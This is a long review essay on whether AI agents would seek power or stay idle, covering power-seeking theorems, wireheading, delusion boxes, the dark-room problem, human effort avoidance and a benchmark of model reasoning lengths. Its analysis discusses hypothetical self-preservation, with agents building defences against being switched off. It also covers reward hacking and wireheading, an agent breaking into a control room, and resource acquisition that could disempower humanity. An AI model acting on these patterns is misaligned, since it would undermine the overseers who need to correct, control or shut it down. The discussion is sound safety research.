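This difficulty matters less for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power includes nearly everything any other position offers, so it would tempt most agents. Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that already expect a very good outcome without it and for cases where seeking it has severe drawbacks. Where several powerful agents hold each other in check, he expects us to learn much less from the theorems, because seeking power is then risky and rules out other things an agent may want.

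### What happens when acting has a cost

Tarsney leaves it to others to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power under particular assumptions. Suppose an agent can stay put and get one outcome, or act and choose among three others. Its utilities for the four outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent acts with probability 3/4.

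Now suppose that acting costs δ, in the same units as utility. Let x be the utility of staying put and m the utility of the best of the other three. The agent acts when m − δ is greater than x. For a given m above δ, this has a probability of m − δ, and the probability density of m is 3m². The overall probability of acting is therefore

P = ∫ from δ to 1 of (m − δ) × 3m² dm = 1 − δ − (1 − δ⁴)/4

At δ = 0.25, this is about 50%, so the agent is as likely to stay put as to act. At δ = 0.5, it is about 27%, so most agents stay put even though acting offers three times as many outcomes. With n outcomes to choose from, the formula becomes

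P = 1 − δ − (1 − δ^(n+1))/(n + 1)

| Outcomes available by acting | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 65% | 50% | 27% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% | 66% | 41% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% | 74% | 49% |

A cost on action can reverse the agent's tendency to act, though giving the agent more outcomes to choose from can restore it. The probability of acting never rises above 1 − δ, so at δ = 0.5 even an unlimited choice of outcomes can't make the agent more likely to act than not.

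A cost of 0.5 is very high, however, because it is half the difference between the worst and best possible outcomes. At δ = 0.01, the agent acts about 74% of the time, even with only three outcomes to choose from. Someone who expects a rational agent to do little because action has a cost must therefore expect that cost to be large compared with everything the action could achieve.

The result also depends on what we assume about the agent's goals. Suppose each outcome is either satisfactory to the agent, with a value of 1, or worthless, with a value of 0, and that 90% of outcomes are satisfactory. If acting has no cost and a coin toss settles ties, the agent acts about 55% of the time. With any cost between 0 and 1, however small, it acts only when staying put is worthless and some other outcome is satisfactory. This happens about 10% of the time, even when acting offers 100 outcomes. If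 only 10% of outcomes are satisfactory, the agent acts about 24% of the time when acting offers three outcomes and 90% of the time when it offers 100. A slight dislike of effort therefore usually keeps an easily satisfied agent still, but has little effect on a demanding agent with many options.

Whether the agent acts also depends on how good its prospects already are. Suppose utilities are again uniform, staying put is worth 0.9 and acting costs 0.05. The agent acts only if some other outcome is worth more than 0.95. The chance of this is about 14% with three other outcomes and over 99% with 100. If acting costs 0.1 or more, the agent never acts. This is a case of Tarsney's exception for agents with good prospects.

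Risk also makes the agent less likely to act. Suppose acting has no other cost but fails a third of the time, and failure leaves the agent with a utility of 0. The probability that it acts is then 2/3 × 3/4 = 50% with three outcomes, and 66% with 100.

A free recharge would bring the probability back up to 75% if δ is an opportunity cost, but not if it is intrinsic. An opportunity cost can also change which position offers more power. Suppose the agent can use its energy now to choose among three outcomes, or save it and choose among five different ones tomorrow. It acts now only if the best of the eight is among the first three, which has a probability of 3/8. The agent is more likely to do nothing today, because waiting gives it more power.

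### Biases instead of near-certainties

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from random goals but draws a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia that chooses among n options, and asks whether we can give any of them a probability above 1/n without knowing what Sia wants. He finds that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep its present desires or lead to more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources.

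The bias against leaving things to chance arises because the expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average over them, and good and bad worlds tend to cancel out. An act with one sure result is more often very good or very bad by Sia's standards, so it is more often the best option. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that in a one-off decision among n acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance, so none can have more than 50%.

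These results apply when Sia may care about the act itself as well as what it leads to. Gallow gives the example of a Sia that wants to calculate digits of pi and might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to turn humanity's atoms to other uses. Sia can therefore dislike an act in itself, but because its desires are random, it is equally likely to enjoy the act.

Sia's bias towards keeping its desires arises much as the bias does in the example with four outcomes. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that it will certainly choose the first prize. It compares the better of two futures with a single one. If each of the three futures is equally likely to be its favourite, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

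Sia can sometimes keep more choices open by waiting than by acting. In another of Gallow's examples, it can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends as soon as it takes one. With five prizes, each equally likely to be its favourite, Sia takes the first only one time in five. A bias towards more choices can also put Sia's life at risk. In one of Gallow's games, the bias favours a round of Russian roulette, which leads to another choice if Sia survives, over a safe option that ends the game.

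One of Gallow's propositions says that, for any two complete plans, Sia is as likely to prefer the one as the other. This does not by itself rule out convergence on gathering resources. In the example with four outcomes, each of the three plans that begin with acting is as likely to be better than staying put as to be worse, yet the best of the four plans begins with acting three times out of four. To predict Sia's first move, we have to count all the plans that begin with each possible move.

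A stronger reply is that in Gallow's models, an action can put Sia in a better position to pursue its goals later only by giving it more choices. The models leave out actions such as building a tool. Suppose an agent wants a room at a certain temperature, which is equally likely to be anywhere within ten degrees of the present one. It can change the temperature by up to one degree, or first build a heat pump that lets it change the temperature by up to ten. It loses 1 unit of utility for each degree between the final temperature and its goal. If building the pump involves no loss of utility, the pump helps in 90% of cases. If building it loses the agent 3 units, the agent builds it only when its goal is more than four degrees away. This happens 60% of the time, so the agent would build the pump for most goals even at a considerable loss of utility.

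Gallow's assumptions about desires make this kind of result hard to get. He treats the value of each world as independent of the others, so learning that Sia likes a room at 20 degrees is no evidence about whether it would like 21. With such desires, the ability to move further in a chosen direction has no special value. Most goals a developer would give an AI are different, because getting closer to the target usually has some value. But Gallow is right that tools and better thinking can also make the future less predictable, which would count against them in his model.

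Gallow's argument is stronger when he separates what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he says, but he won't try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take. He also notes that more options take longer to consider. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer for intrinsic costs, because greater intelligence needn't make an agent dislike effort any less. It is less convincing for opportunity costs, because an agent that can earn a billion dollars in an afternoon gives up much less for the money than Gallow would, whatever else it wants to do with its time.

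### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often treat as one. The weakest is that certain things, such as money, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue those things. The strongest is that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the strongest claim would support the fear of an existential catastrophe.

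An agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it, because it has other goals too. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the model with four outcomes, these concerns would add to δ. An agent that does pursue money may still stop well short of causing a catastrophe, just as very few people who want a monthly salary also want to control the world.

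Thorstad accepts that Turner and colleagues have shown something about keeping options open, but denies that this gives agents a reason to disempower people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents which care about the future nearly as much as the present would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad replies that "power" in their sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could be to save whales or drink green tea. Tarsney also shows that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever any of the others suggested, they all have absolute power over the toppings.

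Thorstad also questions the method of counting states. Suppose that designers replace an agent's single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that it can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could easily remove the danger. If a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the argument that agents avoid being switched off loses its support.

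The same problem affects the example with four outcomes. If we divide staying put into three outcomes with independent utilities, the probability of acting falls from 75% to 50%, even if the three differ only in which sheep the agent counts. The natural fix is to treat outcomes as different only if the difference could matter to the agent, but that requires some knowledge of its goals, which the theorems were meant to avoid needing. If the agent's goal concerns the outside world, we know enough to treat Dreamland as a single outcome, so acting still offers more outcomes than staying put.

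His most important objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he gives these four outcomes would lead him to commit a crime, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing made such values unlikely. Training might also make them unlikely in an AI, and the theorems don't model training.

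Thorstad's earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises a related problem. Models of power-seeking often assume an agent that is wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. Part of the answer is that an agent can understand a moral reason without caring about it, but as Thorstad says, anyone who expects this indifference has to argue for it. As evidence that AI systems would respond to such reasons, he told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, but a model's answer to such a question is fairly weak evidence of what it would do with the means to act.

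Tarsney says that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reply to anyone who is reassured that the theorems prove only a bias towards power-seeking. But we would need to know how developers train such an agent to justify the 50% figure, since assuming random goals only reflects our ignorance of its goals.

A cloud-based software agent with access to a company's credit card could widen its options by renting more servers, but the theorems don't prove that it would. They don't establish that its behaviour fits a utility function, that it would think of renting servers, or that it would count the company's money as a cost. They also can't show whether training has given it a goal that more servers would help it achieve, or a habit of stopping when the job is done.

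## Agents that could satisfy themselves without acting

The power-seeking theorems assume that an agent has to change the world to get what it wants. An agent that could satisfy itself more directly, for example by changing the number that records its reward, might have no use for more servers or money.

### The Lebowski theorem

The best-known version of this idea is a tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who proposed that no superintelligent AI would bother with "a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, though it is a conjecture without a proof. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek and presents it as a reply to Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclip factories.

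In the forum post *The Lebowski Theorem*'s charitable reading of the argument, an AI clever enough to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips could more easily bribe somebody to change its source code, copy itself with an easier reward function, or fire gamma rays at the memory that holds its score. Researchers call this kind of shortcut wireheading.

Those tricks may well be easier than converting the Earth into factories, but the agent has a reason to use them only if they give it what it wants. A student who wants high marks has a reason to change them in the school's computer, but one who wants to speak French has no reason to, even if it's easy.

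### Which agents would use a delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) works out which idealised agents would take such a shortcut. It imagines a delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs. At each step, the agent gives the box a program d. If the environment sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ) instead. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

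An agent that maximises reward receives the reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of its observation. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so, at the latest, once it believes the box exists with a probability above

1/(2 − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 67%. If r̄ is 0.9, it is 91%, because an agent that already does well has less to gain.

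Another of their agents has a goal that depends only on what it observes, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. If the agent needs ten steps to actually reach the goal and three to fake the right observations with the box, it will use the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 2^(3 − 10), or about 0.8%. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly will also use the box, setting it to produce predictable inputs.

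Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It learns most from observations it didn't expect, and it can't learn much about the outside world from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not as rigorous theorems, and their agents have unlimited computing power.

### Judging plans by present goals

Ring and Orseau's second agent had a goal but still used the box, because faked observations satisfied the goal as well as real ones. The result changes if the goal concerns the world itself rather than the agent's observations.

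For example, an agent might choose between making 1,000 paperclips and making none but altering its paperclip counter to read a million. If it values the reading, the first plan is worth 1,000 to it and the second a million. If it values paperclips, it predicts that the second plan will produce a false reading and no paperclips, so that plan is worth nothing to it. Its future self might be satisfied with the reading, but the agent chooses according to its present goal. For the same reason, it would refuse to rewrite itself to stop caring about paperclips.

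In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed building agents that evaluate plans with their own utility function instead of predicting a reward signal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that a reward-maximising agent works against any measure meant to stop it wireheading, whereas with Dewey's design "the problem vanishes". *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a chess program that assigns 1 to winning positions on the board and −1 to losing ones. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours a similar design but notes that the agent needs an accurate model of the world, because a mistaken model can lead it to act against its own goals, as when someone trying to dry his hair mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

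This reply is convincing for an agent that already has a suitable goal. Giving an agent such a goal is harder, since a designer has to write the utility function by hand or let the agent learn it from people. A learning agent may find a new shortcut, and *Embedded Agency* warns that it could drug people to make its job easier.

An AI trained with rewards might come to value the reward itself, or something that usually led to reward, such as finished software. Current models sometimes cheat on tests, but cheating alone doesn't show that a model values its score above everything else. If wireheading led to idleness, teaching an AI not to wirehead would also remove a fairly safe way for it to fail.

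### Protecting the reward

Dewey argued that an agent that rewards itself would still have reason to acquire energy, space and time, and to prevent others from interfering with its rewards.

Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion when they let the environment rewrite an agent's code. In the case they analysed, the only possible replacement was a simple program that set the delusion box to show a reward of 0. The original agent therefore received a reward of 1 exactly when its code was intact. It did best by behaving like an agent whose only goal was to survive.

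This agent can watch for threats and build defences without losing any reward, because the box can keep showing 1 while passing on everything else the agent observes. If somebody has a 10% chance of switching it off each year, it can expect about ten years of reward. Defences that cut the chance to 1% would raise this to about 100 years. An agent with no dislike of effort would keep improving its defences, just as the warehouse robot kept checking its crate.

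*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that a reward-maximising agent of the present kind may not model itself, in which case it can't protect or improve its hardware and may never become superintelligent. However, an agent that could find and alter its own reward memory would presumably need to model at least part of itself, so this argument gives the Lebowski theorem little support.

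By contrast, an agent that only wants its counter to reach the maximum once has nothing left to protect after that and could stop.

### The dark room

By filling its own inputs with something predictable, Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent in effect builds itself a dark room. Neuroscientists and philosophers have debated a similar case since the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle, according to which living things act so as to minimise surprise. (Free energy is a quantity that sets an upper limit on surprise.) The surprise of an observation s is

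−log p(s | m)

where p(s | m) is the probability that the agent's model m gives to s. Critics asked why animals don't find a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses whether an agent that minimises surprise would stay in a dark room, through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on what the agent expects. The inputs in a dark room vary little, but a creature whose model predicts a rich and changing world will find the room surprising and leave.

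For example, suppose a person's model gives darkness and silence a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among eight street scenes. In a dark, silent room where nothing varies, each moment has a surprise of 6.6 bits. In the street, where the eight scenes occur equally often, the surprise is only 3 bits, so the person goes out. A cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 99% has a surprise of about 0.01 bits in the room, so it stays. Friston points out that such animals exist.

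The information theorist Thornton objects that this makes the principle compatible with almost any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium. All of them minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another treats blobs as normal and does nothing. A third wanders about until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, and the fourth recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees.

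In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) develop this objection. They argue that hunger alone wouldn't drive a surprise minimiser out of a dark room, because getting hungrier and then dying is easy to predict. Friston can reply that people predict that they won't linger in dark rooms. But Sun and Firestone doubt that we make such predictions, and they argue that if the theory can add a prediction to fit every action, it explains nothing. For example, it could explain dancing by a prediction that we won't stay still. They compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding, which Noam Chomsky criticised as empty.

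They also ask why an agent would act when it could change its prediction instead. A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can make the prediction true by finding water, or she can predict that she will stay thirsty, which may be easier. Treating the first prediction as fixed doesn't solve the problem, because people who fast or go on hunger strike do revise what they expect to consume.

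Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body's needs have high precision from birth, so the brain gives them a lot of weight. Other predictions gain precision through habit or by learning from other people. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) add in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term has reason to explore, and so to leave the room. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone describe the idea these replies share as a bias towards optimism, in which agents predict full stomachs and then act to make the prediction come true.

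A prediction that an agent won't give up, and acts to fulfil, works much like a goal. Sun and Firestone may be right that this explains little about human motivation, but it does mean that a rational agent has no special reason to prefer a dark room. A designer could build a machine that firmly predicted darkness, and it would stay in the room. Even that machine would have a reason to act if somebody might switch on the light, for example by locking the door.

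### Rewards above and below zero

An agent can also stop by ceasing to exist. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied when this would be the best choice for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and for a version of it that knows its environment from the start. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

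L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here ν(e | h, a) is the probability of observing e after history h and action a. If these probabilities add up to 0.98 over all possible e, the agent has a 2% chance of observing nothing more and taking no further action.

A dead agent receives no more reward, so death has a value of 0, even though nobody specified that value. Suppose the agent expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.5 each. Living is worth 5 and death 0, so it stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, each step is worth −0.5 and living is worth −5, so the agent prefers to die. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change how this type of agent behaves, but here it does because the value of death stays at 0. A designer can avoid the reversal by adding an explicit state for death and shifting its reward along with the others.

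Martin and colleagues proved two results about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

Resting and being switched off can therefore have very different values for an agent. An agent with the dormancy reward described earlier has a strong reason to stay switched on. If it instead gets no reward for resting and loses 0.1 for each hour it runs, it does best to switch itself off when it has no worthwhile task.

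An agent that wants to die might have to act to bring about its death. If it expects to lose 1 unit of reward per step for 1,000 steps, and could reach its own off switch in 50 steps by breaking into a control room, it should break in. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an AI that became capable enough would destroy itself instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk.

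AIXI does not know its environment, and it can become too confident of surviving. Suppose it starts out thinking its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% chance of death per step. After surviving 20 steps, it puts the probability of danger at about 11%, even if the danger is real. Only its own death could correct it, and it can't learn from that. It might then see little point in defending itself. But if it has always avoided a cliff, it can go on believing that jumping off would kill it.

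Martin and colleagues caution that no computer could run these agents and that real ones may behave differently.

### When stopping would be best

The Lebowski theorem leads to inactivity only if an agent values the reward signal itself, can alter the signal more easily than it can earn the reward, and gains nothing by prolonging or protecting the reward. A surprise minimiser should stay in a dark room only if its model predicts darkness more strongly than anything else it could bring about, and the darkness will last without its help. A reward maximiser should choose death if the rewards it expects from living add up to less than zero and it has an easy way to die. If the total is above zero, it can rest only when resting brings as much reward as working and staying alive takes no effort.

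An agent that has secured all the reward it can get may have no preference between resting and moving about, like a warehouse robot with no tasks left.

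## What human and animal effort shows

Most people who expect an intelligent machine to be lazy are probably generalising from humans, who put off hard work, and from animals such as cats, which sleep for much of the day. According to Clark Hull's 1943 law of less work, an animal that can get the same reward in two ways gradually learns to choose the one that takes less work. In 1954, Gordon Allport extended the idea to thinking, writing that effort is disagreeable "except in the area of our most intense interests".

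Hull's law applies to choices between ways of getting the same reward. An animal could follow it and still work all day, by taking the easiest route to one meal and then the easiest route to the next. To predict from the law that an agent will do little, we would also have to assume that the agent turns down work that would bring it more reward.

### Choosing between easy and hard thinking

Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, tested whether people avoid mental effort, which psychologists had mostly taken for granted. In their first experiment, 43 people chose between two decks of cards 500 times. Each card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, they judged whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other,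 so the second deck made people switch tasks far more often. Nobody told them about this difference, but they chose the easier deck 68% of the time.

The experiment ruled out some simpler explanations. People thought the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they had no reason to expect that choosing the easier deck would let them leave sooner. The fourteen who made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they had never noticed any difference between the decks, and they chose the easier one 71% of the time.

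The preference also appeared in four further experiments, including one with subtraction problems.

| People | What made one option harder | Choices of the easier option |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Frequent switches between two number tasks | 68% |
| 24 | Frequent changes in which key to press for a letter | 64% |
| 37, in two groups | Frequent switches, with new-looking options in each run | 67% and 61% |
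| 16 | Subtraction that required carrying a digit | 73% |
| 19 | Frequent switches, with new-looking options in each run | 67% |

These preferences are moderate, since people took the harder option about a third of the time for no extra reward. A small payment could offset them. In another task, people won a game by either filling or clearing a board, and sometimes the board changed partway through so that switching strategy became the quickest way to win. Unpaid players stayed with the slower strategy in 43% of these cases, but chose it only 34% of the time at the start of a game. For 51 players who earned one or ten cents per game, the figures were 32% and 30%, which is not a reliable difference. Players who earned one cent behaved much like those who earned ten.

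If a few cents can offset a dislike of effort, that dislike would hardly restrain an agent with a lot to gain. In the lazy-agent model, these people had a small c.

*Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* (Gendolla, 2025) describes the central claim of motivational intensity theory: effort rises with the demand a person experiences, as long as success is possible and the effort is justified. In one experiment on the theory, people's cardiovascular response, a measure of effort, rose as a mental task went from easy to moderate to hard. They held back when the task was impossible, whereas someone who simply wanted to do as little as possible would have held back earlier.

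Greater intelligence might still make people lazier. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* offers some support for this. Its roughly 800 participants chose the easier of two task-switching options 65% of the time, and those with higher IQs avoided the harder one more. But the correlation was only 0.21, so IQ accounted for about 4% of the variation in avoidance. Participants with higher IQs may also have been quicker to work out which option was easier. In the last experiment in the table, people who had been slower at switching beforehand avoided it more, with a correlation of 0.54.

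### Whether thinking feels unpleasant

Choices alone don't reveal what effort feels like, so David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, combined 170 studies in which people rated a task on the NASA Task Load Index immediately after doing it. This questionnaire has separate questions about how hard people had to work and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. The studies covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including surgeons, fighter pilots and students.

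On a 100-point scale, people rated a task 0.85 points more unpleasant, on average, for each extra point of effort (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). David and colleagues checked whether 15 features of the tasks and the people, such as education, feedback and freedom to decide how to do the task, changed this link. Only the continent made a significant difference, with a weaker but still clear link in Asia.

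David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive. Grund, Roelle and Schmid, in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, call this conclusion premature, and the data do allow other explanations. David and colleagues compared average ratings across groups, and a pattern across groups may not hold within one person. Participants usually got the same payment however hard their task was, so those with hard tasks may have resented the pay more than the thinking. Feeling bad may also lead people to conclude that they worked hard.

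Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that effort and unpleasantness can vary separately. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. Changes in the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46, but effort tended to fall during the task while discomfort rose. Only discomfort predicted whether people would be willing to do the task again. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* found that effort was associated with negative feelings when the task demanded it and with positive feelings when people chose to exert it.

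### What the cost of effort might be

Even if people treat effort as a cost, that cost could be intrinsic or an opportunity cost. Robert Kurzban and colleagues favour the second view, in an account that *When do we experience effort?* quotes and disputes. They argue that the feeling of effort measures what a person gives up by continuing with a task, because the same mental processes could be doing something else. *Feeling the force* explains that the alternative can be as simple as daydreaming, which is immediately rewarding and always available. A hard task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one.

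Suppose the easier deck leaves 60% of a person's attention free, the harder deck leaves 20%, and daydreaming with her full attention would be worth 10 units an hour. She then gets 6 units of daydreaming an hour with the easier deck and 2 with the harder one, so she needs to earn 4 more units an hour from the harder deck to choose it. If she had nothing worth daydreaming about, she would need no extra reward, unless she disliked hard thinking in itself.

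Kool and colleagues describe people as avoiding mental effort for its own sake, and they ruled out the explanation that participants were saving time. But participants could still have been saving attention for their own thoughts. An equivalent of the free recharge in the first section would settle this if experimenters could give people more attention than they could use, which is much harder than charging a robot's battery.

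In Amitai Shenhav and colleagues' theory of the expected value of control, control means the deliberate concentration that keeps someone on a task despite habit or distraction. According to the theory, the brain weighs the reward it expects from a given amount of control against the effort of exerting it, and chooses the amount with the best balance. This is close to the value of computation. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* links the theory to the idea that control takes effort because of the way the brain processes information, for example through a bottleneck that only a few demanding operations can pass at once.

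Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, applies similar reasoning to whole ways of thinking. Researchers work out which strategy would make the best use of limited time and mental capacity, then compare it with what people do. Someone choosing a phone might compare three features instead of thirty because the other 27 would rarely change her choice. Apparent laziness can therefore look sensible. However, a researcher who is free to assume any level of difficulty for thinking can make almost any shortcut look rational, so the analysis explains most when independent evidence shows how demanding thinking is.

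A computer model can show the same avoidance without having feelings or a body. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a model whose training penalises it for departing from a default policy, much as in Ortega and Braun's theory. The researchers trained it on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters when the word may spell a different colour. When they let it choose between a version with many of these conflicts and one with few, it preferred the easier version, as people do. But the penalty was part of its training, so the result doesn't show that a system without one would avoid hard tasks.

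### Saving energy

Another explanation is that people avoid hard thinking to save energy. The brain uses energy whether or not someone is concentrating, so choosing the easier deck saves only the extra energy that hard thinking takes. If that amount is small, it can't explain the choice, unless people evolved to respond to much smaller savings than they now need.

The experiments give some reason to doubt the energy account. Players who earned one cent per game mostly stopped avoiding the switch, although the payment did not replenish their glucose. This doesn't rule the account out, because the money may have given them a better reason to use the energy they had. But Kool and colleagues' participants came from university communities in the United States and the Netherlands, where food was presumably easy to get, so they would have had little reason to save energy for later. Either they were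 saving something else or they had a dislike of effort that persists when food is plentiful.

People don't always save energy when they move, either. *Asymmetric valuation of gains and losses in effort-based decision making* describes an experiment by Kistemaker and colleagues in which a machine pushed on people's arms so that their usual path no longer took the least energy. They practised the lower-energy path but then went back to their usual one. This may be because energy matters less than habit or accuracy. The paper supports a different explanation, that people mind an increase in effort more than they welcome an equal decrease.

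### Seeking out effort

People also climb mountains and run ultramarathons. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) argues that people and other animals sometimes choose things precisely because they take effort, and that effort can add to the value of what it produces.

David and colleagues reply that people do such things despite the effort. A chess player may put up with the strain of thinking because she enjoys winning and feeling competent. This explanation is hard to refute because a feeling of mastery usually requires effort. If a climber refuses a cable car to the same summit, she may value the effort itself or an achievement that only effort can give her. We don't need to know which to predict whether she will climb.

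Experience can change how much effort an animal will make. David and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times for a reward, while another had to do it once. The first group later worked harder at a new task, pressing a lever. Each group had only five rats, but the experiment is one of many on what psychologists call learned industriousness. In *Worth the work?* (2023), Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz found that how averse two macaques were to physical effort depended on the effort they had made before. The c in the lazy agent's utility function would therefore have to change with experience to describe these animals.

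### Why animals rest so much

Some animals that people think of as restless and endlessly hungry spend about a fifth of their time looking for food and 68% at rest, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Life in the Slow Lane*. Herbers (1981), in *Time resources and laziness in animals*, explained such idleness with a model in which an animal, like a thermostat, starts looking for food when it is hungry and stops when it is full. This is good enough if the goal is to stay alive, and it leaves a lot of spare time. The model does not assume that animals optimise anything.

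Suppose an animal uses one unit of energy an hour and gains five for each hour of foraging. It has to forage 20% of the time. It would need only 10% if foraging brought in ten units an hour, and 50% if it brought in two. So this animal does less as its work becomes more productive. Omohundro's chess robot, which could always use more hardware, instead bought more as the price fell.

Jeschke (2007), in *When carnivores are “full and lazy”*, found that carnivores often eat their fill. He compared the energy they needed with how often they killed prey, and estimated that they ate their fill 88% of the time on average across 16 species of birds and mammals.

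Herbers defined laziness as idle time that serves no function, but some idle time may serve one, such as avoiding predators. Anna Dornhaus and Daniel Charbonneau found that some *Temnothorax rugatulus* ants are inactive most of the time. Lab Manager's report on their work suggests that this inactivity may have evolved because it is useful, in which case it would help the colony succeed.

### What carries over to an artificial agent

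Kurzban's account applies to any agent whose capacity is limited and has more than one use, including an AI system with two jobs for one processor. But as capacity grows, the agent gives up less of one job by working on the other. Unlike a person, who can't add a second brain, an AI system might be able to rent a second processor and do both jobs at once.

People may also dislike effort for its own sake. If so, the dislike may come from ancestors who often went short of food and did better when they wasted less energy, and, as Bostrom argued, an artificial mind need not share it. Training might give an AI system a similar dislike, for instance by penalising long answers, or produce the reverse by rewarding persistence, and we can't predict which from human psychology.

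We also cannot assume that an AI system's needs would run out as an animal's do. In Herbers's account, an animal rests once it is full because it no longer has a reason to hunt. If a system's goal is to earn as much money as possible, no amount would be enough.

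## Experiments on how much language models think

Researchers can count a language model's reasoning tokens and then check whether more or fewer of them would have led to a better answer. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) does this with a laboratory problem. An agent must estimate how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. The agent sees the results of one heating experiment, can design four more, and interprets the results with a simulator that may leave out real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the plate. For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

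On the 38 tasks with missing physics, the amount of thinking made a large difference to some models and none to others.

| Model | Setting | Output tokens per task (median) | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Default | 3,300 | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 19,200 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Medium | 4,100 | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Default | 20,800 | 99% |
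| Claude Opus 5.5 | Default | 3,500 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 5,100 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 47,200 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 75,700 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Default | 800 | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Thinking on | 8,200 | 21% |

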